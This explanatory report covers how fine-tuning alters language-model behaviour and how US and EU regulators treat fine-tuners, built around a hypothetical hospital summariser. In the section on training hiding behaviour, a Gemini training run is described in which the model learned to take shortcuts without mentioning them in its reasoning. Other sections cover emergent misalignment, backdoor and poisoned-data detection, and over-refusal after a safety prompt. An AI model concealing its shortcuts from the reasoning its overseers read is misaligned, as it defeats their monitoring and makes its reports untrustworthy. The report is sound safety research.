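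*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject leaves traces researchers can read in this way. This could help an outside reviewer who has the weights but not the training data. The hospital already knows that it trained on discharge letters, so it would learn little from finding a trace of them. It needs to detect much finer differences, such as the effect of keeping near-duplicates.

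Activations can also help trace bad training data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, mixed a small number of harmful examples into ordinary instruction data and fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion weights using LoRA. They represented each example by the model's activations at the end of the prompt and by the change in the first answer token's activations that would make the answer more probable. They then ranked the training examples by how similar their representations were to that of a harmful output.

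The team had planted more than 99% of the ten highest-ranked examples and at least 96% of the top 250. With a standard influence function, planted examples made up 3.5% or less of the top ten. With LESS, a method based on weight gradients, they made up 90% to 98% of the top ten but only 24% to 29% of the top 250.

The planted examples were very unlike the rest, so finding them was easier than solving the hospital's problem. The method might find a batch of letters from one department that used the wrong template. But the experiment only measured how well the method found planted examples, not how well its scores predict the effect of removing ordinary letters that differ only slightly in quality.

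### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A list of a thousand or more activations is hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites it as a few active "features", which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate them most. For activations a, it computes features f and then uses them to rebuild the original list:

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction â, and the second penalises feature activity, so only a few features are active for any one token.

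A crosscoder does the same for two models at once. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes one for a small model with 960 activations per token in the layer studied. The crosscoder combines the 960 activations from the base model with the 960 from the fine-tuned model and learns 30,720 features for the combined list. A feature that helps rebuild the fine-tuned model's activations but not the base model's may represent something fine-tuning added.

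Crosscoders tend to miss such features. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), their training favours features that the models share, because one shared feature reduces the error for both. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning causes, and proposes a version designed to detect them.

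A crosscoder can easily miss a subtle change. Suppose a typical activation vector has a length of 10 and fine-tuning shifts it by 0.5. The shift is then 0.5²/10², or 0.25%, of the squared length, so a crosscoder that rebuilds 99% of the squared length could leave it out completely. Training a sparse autoencoder on the activation differences, Δa, avoids this because the subtraction removes everything the two models share. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compares this design with a crosscoder.

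Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to study how fine-tuning changes behaviour, including emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They can also experiment without retraining, by switching a feature off and observing what the model does. Suppose the hospital finds a feature that is active on stopped drugs and stronger after fine-tuning. If switching it off makes the model list more stopped drugs, the feature is part of why the model leaves them out.

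But it explains the model without showing which part of the recipe caused the change. To learn whether the near-duplicate letters produced the feature, the hospital would have to train a model without them. It would also need models that differ only in their seed, because two runs of the same recipe will not have identical activations. Once the hospital has trained these models, it has done the ablation, and counting each model's omissions would answer its question more directly.

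Saved checkpoints can partly trace a change to its cause without retraining. If the hospital saves the model after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, it can see at which stage a feature appeared. But this doesn't show what preference training would have done after a different first stage.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers find one by averaging the activations for answers that show the trait and subtracting the average for answers that do not. Adding the vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Before training, a team can also measure how far each training example points along the vector and flag those that point furthest.

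*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for four traits from early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, and these vectors still worked on the finished model. The paper concludes that later training mostly adjusts how strongly a trait appears, and that most of the suppression of traits happens during direct preference optimisation. Earlier research summarised in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* similarly found that fine-tuning mainly adjusts abilities the model already has.

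If that holds for the hospital's model, the team could find a vector for omission in the base model and use it to screen its letters. But nobody knows whether omitting medicines corresponds to a single vector, as a broad trait seems to. An omission may instead depend on the drug, the layout of the letter or the length of the summary.

Luo and colleagues tested this kind of screening. They found a direction for unanswerable questions, flagged the training examples that lay furthest along it, and rewrote the answers in those examples. Rewriting the answers to encourage a reply weakened the model's tendency to decline about as much as rewriting examples chosen by influence scores. Rewriting them to decline strengthened that tendency only a little, probably because many of the flagged examples already declined. Screening with the direction picked out examples that displayed the behaviour, which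 are not always the ones worth changing.

Attribution can also use such a direction instead of the query's loss. Sindlinger and colleagues describe work by Kowal and colleagues in which a measure based on the target concept found relevant examples more directly than the usual loss, which turned up examples that shared general concepts with the query. Such a measure could be better for tracing habits than the probability of one summary.

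### Single neurons

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought that each neuron, the basic unit of a network, mixed several unrelated concepts. But neurons may be easier to interpret than they thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. They then used neurons to trace which parts of a network contribute to an output.

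Comparing models by their neurons could be simpler because fine-tuning does not renumber them. A team can compare neuron 1,000 in the base model with neuron 1,000 in the fine-tuned one without first training a crosscoder. However, the same neuron may function somewhat differently after fine-tuning.

### What a hospital can do with these methods

Influence scores are most useful for deciding which training letters doctors should read. For instance, Li, Le and colleagues found that their method and LoGRA both ranked the same training example in OLMo-3-7B's fine-tuning data as the most influential for many different queries. In it, the user presented a request for discriminatory text as fiction, and the answer added a disclaimer and then complied. The search based on similar internal representations had not found this example.

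The hospital could test whether this works on its own letters. It would take summaries that left out a medicine, pair each with a corrected version, and rank the training letters by the difference in their influence on the two versions. Doctors would then read the 50 highest-ranked letters, 50 from a keyword search for the missing medicines and 50 chosen at random, without knowing how each was chosen. At five minutes per letter, that takes 12.5 hours. If the influence list contains no more faulty target summaries than the keyword list, the hospital can use keyword search instead.

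If doctors find faulty summaries, they can correct them, and the team can retrain the model with and without the corrections to see whether they helped. Because the model is small, eleven runs of each version would cost only about $175. A developer whose training runs take months has a stronger reason to rely on estimates, but also finds them much harder to check.

Interpretability can suggest what to test. If a neuron that responds to stopped drugs has become weaker, the team can collect 100 letters that mention stopped drugs and count the errors in the summaries. Evidence from inside a model cannot replace that count, whatever weight regulators give it, because a feature for blood thinners may work in every letter the team inspects and still fail in one letter out of 1,000.

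## What harm can a higher task score hide?

The hypothetical hospital counts omitted medicines, so it will notice if fine-tuning makes omissions more common, but it can easily miss changes in behaviour that it doesn't count. Suppose a letter gives two different doses of apixaban. The base model might point out the conflict, while the fine-tuned model might pick one dose without comment because it was trained on 5,000 confident half-page summaries. If few of the test letters contain such a conflict, the fine-tuned model can score higher and still be more dangerous.

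Most research on such side effects looks at whether a model refuses harmful requests. A program that summarises letters will receive few harmful requests, but refusal is easy to test. It is also a good example of behaviour that a developer trained into the base model and that a hospital's own data does not reinforce.

### Why harmless data can change other behaviour

The objective in supervised fine-tuning rewards only making the target answers more probable. If a change to the weights improves the summaries but weakens refusals, the objective does not penalize the weaker refusals. LoRA does not prevent this, because its correction BA acts on every input, including those unrelated to discharge letters.

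One explanation for the damage is forgetting, in which learning new material weakens older behaviour that relied on the same weights. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in a medical version of Llama 2, in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. They used harmful and harmless prompts to locate a "refusal direction", much as researchers find a persona vector. When the medical model read harmful prompts, one layer's output along its refusal direction was about a quarter weaker than in the original model. Almost none of the loss came from changes to that layer's own weights, so earlier layers must have been passing on a weaker signal.

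The format of the fine-tuning examples is another possible cause. Safety training often works mainly through the first few words of an answer, according to research cited in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026). Suppose a model responds to a harmful request by starting to refuse 98% of the time and starting to help 2% of the time. Fine-tuning on summaries that always begin directly with the content could make a helpful opening more likely on every prompt. If it multiplied the odds of a helpful opening by 50, the model would start to help with the harmful request about half the time. Many discharge summaries are also lists, and Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematics tended to weaken safety most.

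A model can also generalise too broadly from narrow data. If every training example gives a complete answer, the model may learn to give one even when it lacks the information. In more extreme cases, narrow training has changed a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

### What ordinary training data did to refusals

Fraser and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on ordinary data. They took 14,624 examples each from versions of two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, without safety-related questions. They trained every combination of model and dataset with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. With a further experiment on Llama, this gave 150 fine-tuned checkpoints.

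The team then gave the models 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench test. Another language model judged whether each answer fulfilled the request, and the harmfulness score is the share of answers that did. The score rose substantially for all four combinations of model and dataset. Further passes either raised it again or left it at the higher level.

The size of the rise depended partly on the seed. The range was widest for Llama after four passes through Dolly, from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores, which generally varied more after fine-tuning than before.

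In a further experiment, the team kept the questions from both datasets but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama itself. Training on these answers reduced safety far less. With the Dolly questions, the model became safer after one pass through the data, though it ended slightly less safe than it started. Both experiments used LoRA with the same settings, so the training procedure alone can't explain the large losses, and something about the new answers must have mattered.

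The experiment cannot separate the effect of the answers' content from the effect of their format, because the model's own answers were familiar in both respects. A model also gives its own answers a high probability before fine-tuning, so training on them probably changes the weights less. Fraser and colleagues ran this test only on Llama.

The paper also leaves unclear which models the team started from. It describes both as instruction-tuned but links to the versions released before instruction training. If the team used those versions, part of the rise in harmfulness may have come from the models learning to follow instructions in general. That would also help explain why training Llama on its own answers had so little effect, since those answers could not teach it to follow instructions better than it already did.

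The score measures whether a model complies with a request, not how harmful its answer is. Fraser and colleagues also measured the toxicity of answers to requests for hate speech. After training on Dolly, toxicity rose in Mistral's answers but changed much less in Llama's. One Llama answer counted as fulfilling a request for insults even though it contained nothing offensive.

### Smaller losses in medicine, law and finance

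Paramkusham fine-tuned three small models on medical, legal and financial data. One of them, TinyLlama, refused none of the harmful requests even before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could not lower its refusal rate. The table shows the averages for the other two across three seeds. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

| Model and measure | Before | Medicine | Law | Finance |
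|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, harmful requests not refused | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmful requests not refused | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, TruthfulQA score | 53.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, TruthfulQA score | 43.4 | 40.8 | 45.6 | 45.6 |

Both models refused less often after training in every field, but mostly by a few points. The effect on truthfulness depended on the model. Financial data lowered Gemma's score by 5.6 points and raised Llama's by 2.1. A hospital that checked only refusals would have underestimated the damage to Gemma. Llama's small drop in refusals after legal and financial training would not have shown up in a check of truthfulness alone.

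Paramkusham repeated these runs with misleading statements added to some of the training examples, and in some cases with wrong labels. These changes had no consistent effect on either measure, so fine-tuning on data without obvious faults is also a concern.

The first version of the paper reported that legal training made Llama comply with 70% of harmful requests. The scoring program looked for refusal phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but the model often wrote a curly one, so the program counted those refusals as compliance. When Paramkusham corrected the program and scored the same answers again, the figure fell to 10.2%.

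### Medical models compared with their base models

Three recent studies compared medical models directly with the models they came from. Their results point in different directions.

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models uphold medical ethics in three-turn Japanese conversations in which the user's requests become harder to justify. Two LLM judges scored each answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Qwen3-8B averaged 5.60, while II-Medical-8B, a medical model built from it, averaged 4.50. At 32 billion parameters, the base model scored 6.40 and its medical version 4.85.

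When people graded a sample of the answers, their scores differed from the judges' by an average of 1.5 points. Such errors should largely cancel out over the roughly 7,000 answers from each model, unless the judges consistently scored one model too high or too low because of its style. The larger weakness is that one developer made both medical models, so the two comparisons may reflect that developer's training methods more than medical training in general. The conversations also put the models under pressure that they would not face when writing a discharge letter.

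The stress test by Shen and colleagues is closer to the hospital's work. It compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical dialogues and exam questions. In one task, a patient's account contradicted the clinical findings, for example by denying drinking when blood tests suggested alcohol-related liver damage. In another, the researchers described urgent problems in everyday language instead of medical terms. To test fairness, they changed details such as the patient's sex, age or place of residence and checked whether the model still extracted the same clinical facts.

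| Result | Qwen3-8B | Medical version |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the tidy version of the contradiction cases | 33 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Right answers abandoned after a contradiction | 9 of 33 (27.3%) | 14 of 28 (50.0%) |
| Right answers about urgency abandoned after rewording | 8 of 38 (21.1%) | 10 of 34 (29.4%) |
| Pairs of patients treated differently | 6 of 40 | 13 of 40 |

The medical version did worse in every row. On another task, which mixed strong emotion into the patient's account, its score for extracting information rose from 0.05 to 0.27, but the best model scored 6.14.

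The evidence for Shen and colleagues' conclusion that medical fine-tuning systematically harmed safety is weaker than it looks. They tested the fairness result against DeepSeek and Gemini, which treated only 4 of 40 pairs differently, but not against the base model. A standard test comparing the fine-tuned and base models on fairness (13 pairs against 6) gives a p-value of about 0.11, as does a test on abandoned answers (14 of 28 against 9 of 33). If fine-tuning had no effect, each difference would be at least this large about one time in nine. The study also covers only one fine-tuned model. Its results are a good reason to test for these problems, but they don't establish how large the problems are.

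In the paper's own results, the medical version was already wrong on more of the tidy cases (12 of 40 against 7 for contradictions, and 6 of 40 against 2 for urgency). This suggests that scores on those cases did give some warning, though the paper says they gave none.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) covered far more medical models. It put each model in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room and gave it 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. An LLM judge decided whether each response violated medical ethics. Seven of 14 medical models had lower violation rates than their base models. The average change was a drop of 3.4 percentage points, well within the range of chance (p = 0.45).

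That average hides consistent differences between recipes. The UltraMedical models were safer than their base models, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe than its base model at 4 billion weights and safer at 27 billion. Medical training therefore has no single predictable effect on safety, so a hospital can't infer the effect of its own recipe from the results of another.

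The choice of base model made a larger difference. The median violation rate was 72.8% for models with open weights and 23.7% for proprietary ones, although newer and larger open models tended to do better. A hospital that keeps its records on site has to use an open model, so its safeguards may be weaker even before fine-tuning.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a surprising side effect of fine-tuning. In the original experiment, described by Fraser and colleagues, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers have since produced similar effects by training models on bad medical advice.

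The best current explanation is that the model learns what kind of character would write the answers it is fine-tuned on. In its original training, a language model is trained on text by careful, careless and malicious writers, and learns to imitate all of them. Insecure code offered without a warning is more likely to come from a careless or malicious writer. Fine-tuning can therefore make such code more probable by strengthening the model's tendency to imitate that kind of writer, which also affects its answers about other subjects.

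One of the original controls supports this explanation. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, training on the same code did not produce the broad effect. Researchers at OpenAI later used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after training that did produce it. They found features associated with disreputable characters and could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by adjusting those features. Persona vectors are also consistent with this explanation.

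This explanation does not account for the losses that Fraser and colleagues found, because Dolly and Alpaca contain ordinary, helpful answers that imply no bad character. Forgetting or format is a more plausible cause of those losses. The hospital's letters also contain occasional mistakes rather than consistently harmful advice, so its model is more likely to lose caution than to develop emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment would be a more realistic concern if, for example, a faulty program had generated thousands of target summaries with the same dangerous error.

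### When training hides the behaviour it was meant to stop

Sometimes a measure improves because the model has stopped showing a problem that it still has. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes such a case. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model, at least in part, to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. Anyone who judged the run by reading that reasoning would have seen a large improvement and missed the rise in unmentioned shortcuts. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

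This was an accident in one training run, so the percentages may not apply to other models, but the mechanism is general. Suppose the hospital's model writes out its reasoning before each summary, and sometimes writes that the letter gives no dose and that it will assume the usual one. If the hospital penalises such sentences, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer guessing, or by guessing without saying so in its reasoning. The second is often easier to learn. It would be better for the hospital to compare the doses in the summaries with those in the letters, and not penalise the reasoning, so that it remains useful for finding errors.

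### Do repairs keep the task gains?

The easiest fix is to add a reminder to the prompt. When Nakao and Takemoto told the 17 least safe models in their study to act responsibly, the average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder also made the small MedGemma model useless as a robot attendant, because the share of harmless instructions it refused rose from 7.0% to 96.3%.

A second approach is to train for safety as well as for the task. Paramkusham tried three ways of doing this, and none made the two models with working refusals safer:

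| Repair | Average change in harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|
| Preference training after fine-tuning | −0.1 points |
| Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data | +9.6 points |
| Adding a separately trained safety adapter | +1.3 points |

In preference training, the loss for each pair of answers is −ln σ(m), where m measures how much more the model has come to favour the better answer and σ converts m to a value between 0 and 1. A model that has learned nothing has m = 0 and a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. The loss in Paramkusham's training logs stayed at about 0.693 throughout, so the model learned almost nothing from preference training. The method might work with more pairs or a higher learning rate.

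The mixed-in examples did harm because most of them were just helpful answers. When Paramkusham used a safety adapter trained on examples from the same collection, without any specialist training, it raised Gemma's rate of unrefused requests from 1.5% to 24.5%. Results also varied widely between seeds. With financial data, three seeds of the same Gemma recipe failed to refuse 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5% of harmful requests. A team that trained only the first would have thought the repair had worked. The experiment is therefore evidence against this choice of examples, but it leaves open whether examples of well-judged refusals would help.

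The separately trained adapter harmed refusals the least, but it lowered Gemma's TruthfulQA score by a further 3.8 points. Paramkusham's comparison of repairs covers refusals and truthfulness, so it doesn't show how well the models kept their medical, legal or financial skills.

Chhabra and colleagues tested that more directly in November 2026 with a repair called SPECTRA, which requires no retraining. It takes the refusal direction r from the original model and edits the fine-tuned model's weights in one layer to strengthen the signal along it. If h is the output of part of that layer, the edited version is:

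h′ = h + βr, where β = α × (r · Πh)

Here α sets the strength of the repair, and Π keeps only the part of h that resembles the layer's typical output on harmful prompts. With α at 0.05, if r · Πh is 20 for a harmful request, the edit adds 1.0 times the refusal direction. If r · Πh is 1 for an ordinary discharge letter, the edit adds 0.05 times the refusal direction and hardly affects the summary.

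The researchers tried this on five existing fine-tuned models. The table shows how often each model answered harmful requests from its field and how it scored on a test of that field. In the law test, the model has to decide whether evidence counts as hearsay.

| Fine-tuned model | Harmful answers before | After | Field test before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% | 41.7 | 41.7 |
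| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | 65.2 | 63.0 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.0% | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | 68.0 | 66.7 |

All five models gave fewer harmful answers, although the Llama finance model gave only two fewer across 142 requests. Their field scores changed little. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, compared with average rises of 7.5 to 94.0 points for five rival methods. The Gemma finance model had the largest safety gain but also the largest loss on a general test, falling from 91.0 to 86.0 on yes-or-no questions.

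This is the most promising of the repairs, but the evidence for it is limited. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024. The researchers had to choose different settings for each model, so a hospital would need one set of harmful and harmless prompts to choose the settings and another to test the result. On a test of longer conversations, the repair more than halved one model's score for remembering instructions and more than doubled another's, but all the scores were low, so the changes may be noise.

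The field scores also show only that the repaired models did about as well as before the repair, not how much of that ability came from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had added little, as was true of many older medical models, the hospital could avoid the damage by using the base model.

This repair strengthens refusals, but nobody has shown that it restores a model's tendency to point out conflicting doses or to treat similar patients alike, so the hospital has to test those behaviours separately. Doctors could plant a contradiction in each of 100 letters and remove a dose from each of another 100. The team would then run the base model and the fine-tuned model on all 200 letters and count how often each one flags the problem. Checking the 400 summaries at five minutes each would take about 33 hours. If the fine-tuned model flags fewer problems, the team can add letters with conflicts and gaps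 to the training data, paired with summaries that point them out. Because this is another round of fine-tuning and can have its own side effects, the team would then have to repeat the count on new letters, along with its original count of omitted medicines.

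## What do regulators ask of organisations that fine-tune models?

Regulators of banks and medical devices in the United States, and of AI in the European Union, mostly want evidence that the finished system works and a record of how the organisation built it. None of their main rules requires the organisation to prove which training choice improved its model. Some regulators also want reasons for the main choices, but an organisation can give a reason such as "a published recipe used this learning rate", which is much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

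The US banking guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative models. The EU's duties for high-risk systems are binding but do not apply until December 2027.

### Model risk at US banks

From 2011, US banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7, which called for documented evidence to support all modelling choices. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

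Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate how likely borrowers are to default. Under the guidance, the bank should check the model's conceptual soundness, which means assessing and documenting its design, including data selection, key modelling choices and assumptions. If the bank left out loans from the pandemic years, for example, it should record that decision and the reasons for it. The people who challenge the design should be independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get it changed.

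Theory can't justify every design, and the Federal Reserve accepts that interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical for some. Neither would show the bank the effect of leaving out the pandemic loans, because an interpretability measure describes only the model the bank trained, and a benchmark compares models that may differ in many ways.

The guidance suggests that testing may include comparing alternative assumptions and methods, which is the closest it comes to suggesting an ablation. For example, the bank could train the model with and without the pandemic loans. But the guidance lists this as one option among several, including testing on new borrowers and on later periods, so a bank could follow it without making this comparison.

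Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, about 40 should default. If 90 do, the bank has good reason to adjust or rebuild the model, though the count doesn't show which training choice caused the error.

The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. The agencies expect the bank to learn about the model's design, development data and performance, but recognise that the vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. A bank that uses a closed fine-tuning service is in this position even though it supplied the training examples.

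The guidance is not enforceable. A bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for ignoring it, but the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It would probably cover a small language model that a bank fine-tuned to output a probability of default, but not one fine-tuned on the same records to write loan summaries. The agencies leave the bank to choose suitable controls for the second model under its own risk management.

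The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many AI problems themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative models, "in the near future".

### What the OCC tells its examiners

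On November 4, 2026, the OCC published a framework that covers generative models. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework as a way to help examiners evaluate how banks use "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The framework's 16 components include model risk, data governance, testing and documentation.

The framework uses only part of the older approach to model risk. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, some established principles may be useful guides for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. Banks may adjust how often and how independently they validate a system based on the harm it could do and how fast it changes. They may also allow for systems that give different answers to the same input or that depend on a model the vendor continually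 updates.

The appropriate amount of testing may depend on how important the use is. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This is the right distinction for fine-tuned models because a model that performs well on average can still make a few serious mistakes.

Before deploying a system, a bank may record what it is for, what data it is allowed to use and when a person must review its output. The bank may then revisit the record after a material change, which would presumably include retraining on new data. Data governance may also cover the data's quality, representativeness and lineage (where it came from and what the bank did to it). A log of cleaning decisions would fit there, but Morrison Foerster mentions no expectation that a bank measure the effect of each decision.

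The framework sorts uses by their potential consequences rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based program that can start payments could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The same fine-tuned model could therefore need stricter checks when its output decides a loan than when it drafts a memo.

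The framework sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Still, a bank would be unwise to ignore a document its examiner may be using. State examiners have similar material. Their agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

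Other banking law is enforceable. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender must do this whatever software it used, but it does not have to explain why it trained the software on one set of loans instead of another.

### Approving changes to a medical device in advance

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A manufacturer that retrains the model inside such a device may need to apply again to the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before selling the new version. The manufacturer can avoid repeated applications by getting the FDA to agree to specific changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

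The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts: a description of the planned changes; a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them; and an impact assessment, which covers their benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that reads hospital letters and recommends when patients should restart a blood thinner after surgery. The company plans to retrain the model every year on letters from new customers. It also plans to let the software use kidney test results from a second laboratory system.

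Its protocol would cover four things. The data management section would state which letters the company will collect, who will label them and how it will keep test cases separate. The retraining section would state which parts of the model can change and what triggers a new run. The performance evaluation section would set out the test and the pass mark, such as no more than ten dangerous recommendations in 2,000 unseen cases. The update section would describe how the company will deliver the new version to hospitals and what it will tell users. The company can release a retrained model without another application if the model passes and the company has followed the plan.

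The impact assessment should compare the unchanged device with versions that each include one of the changes. It should also discuss how the changes affect each other and what they do together. The invented results below show why that matters.

| Version | Dangerous recommendations in 2,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Current device | 10 |
| Retrained on new letters | 6 |
| With the second laboratory system | 9 |
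| With both changes | 31 |

Each change looks harmless alone, and the differences among the first three versions could be due to chance, but the two changes together triple the number of dangerous recommendations. OpenAI described a similar problem when it tried to explain why GPT-4o had become sycophantic.

Of the rules covered here, this one comes closest to requiring manufacturers to show which change caused which effect. But the manufacturer writes the assessment before making the changes, so much of it is a reasoned forecast. Its discussion of the combined effect does not have to include an experiment like the one in the table. Another limitation is that the assessment covers changes to the device, and one such change can include many training choices. For example, the company's yearly retraining might involve new letters, a stricter rule for duplicates and more passes through the data.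 Comparing the old device with the retrained one would show only the combined effect of all three.

Run-to-run noise matters more here than in an ordinary application, because the FDA is agreeing to a training procedure before anyone has tested the models it will produce. The same procedure could produce a safe model this year and an unsafe one next year. The performance test protects patients from unsafe models only if the company cannot keep retraining until one passes. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing, a company that trains ten of them has about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test cases for each one.

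The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can propose another approach. An authorised plan has more force, because the manufacturer can skip a new application only for changes made as the plan describes.

Device law has no general exemption for generative models, because whether software counts as a device depends on what it is for. But generative models are harder to fit into a plan. A manufacturer that builds on another company's model may not know what that model was trained on, and if it uses the model through an online service, the model could change in ways the plan does not describe. In November 2024, the FDA asked outside advisers how to evaluate devices built on generative models.

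The invented hospital may not need a plan, because in 2016 Congress excluded some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. One condition of the exclusion is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. A family doctor who receives both the summary and the full letter can at least check the summary against the letter. The condition in effect requires an explanation of the recommendation, but not of the training behind it.

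### When a fine-tuner becomes a model provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and for the systems that organisations build with them. A hospital that fine-tunes Llama could in principle have duties under both.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission proposed that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

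The hospital's fine-tuning is nowhere near that. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. With six operations per weight per token, the calculation is:

original training = 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

threshold = 7.2 × 10²³ / 3 = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

one hospital run = 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations

One run uses about 1/83,000 of the threshold, and all 704 runs in the hospital's most thorough plan would together use less than 1% of it. The hospital would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold. That would cost more than half a million dollars in rented processors, compared with about $8 for a normal run. Continued pretraining on a few billion words of medical text would also stay far below the threshold.

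If the modifier doesn't know how much computing the original training took and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, still more than 11,000 times the hospital's run. For models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. An organisation that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification, including the new training data.

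The amount of computing used in fine-tuning is easy to measure, but it is a weak indicator of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In experiments by Fraser and colleagues, one pass through fewer than 15,000 ordinary examples made models comply with many more harmful requests. The computing test makes sense for deciding who should write a model's documentation, but it would be a poor way to decide which fine-tuned models need safety testing.

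### High-risk systems in the EU

Most fine-tuners therefore have to look at what their system does. The Act's high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and helping judges research or interpret the law. A law firm's tool for drafting contracts would usually fall outside these categories. AI in a medical device is also high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside assessor, so the status of the hospital's summariser depends largely on whether it counts as such a device.

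An organisation that builds a high-risk system for its own use is a provider under the Act, just like a company that sells one. An organisation can also become the provider by using a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose or by substantially modifying a system that is already high-risk. These rules apply regardless of the amount of computing used, so an $8 training run could be enough to make an organisation a provider.

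These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties for medical devices may change again, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to regulate AI in these devices mainly through medical device law.

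IBM contrasts the Act with the US banking guidance, noting that the Act covers much more than model validation. It requires risk management throughout the system's life, controls on the quality of training and test data, human oversight, suitable accuracy and robustness, and monitoring after release.

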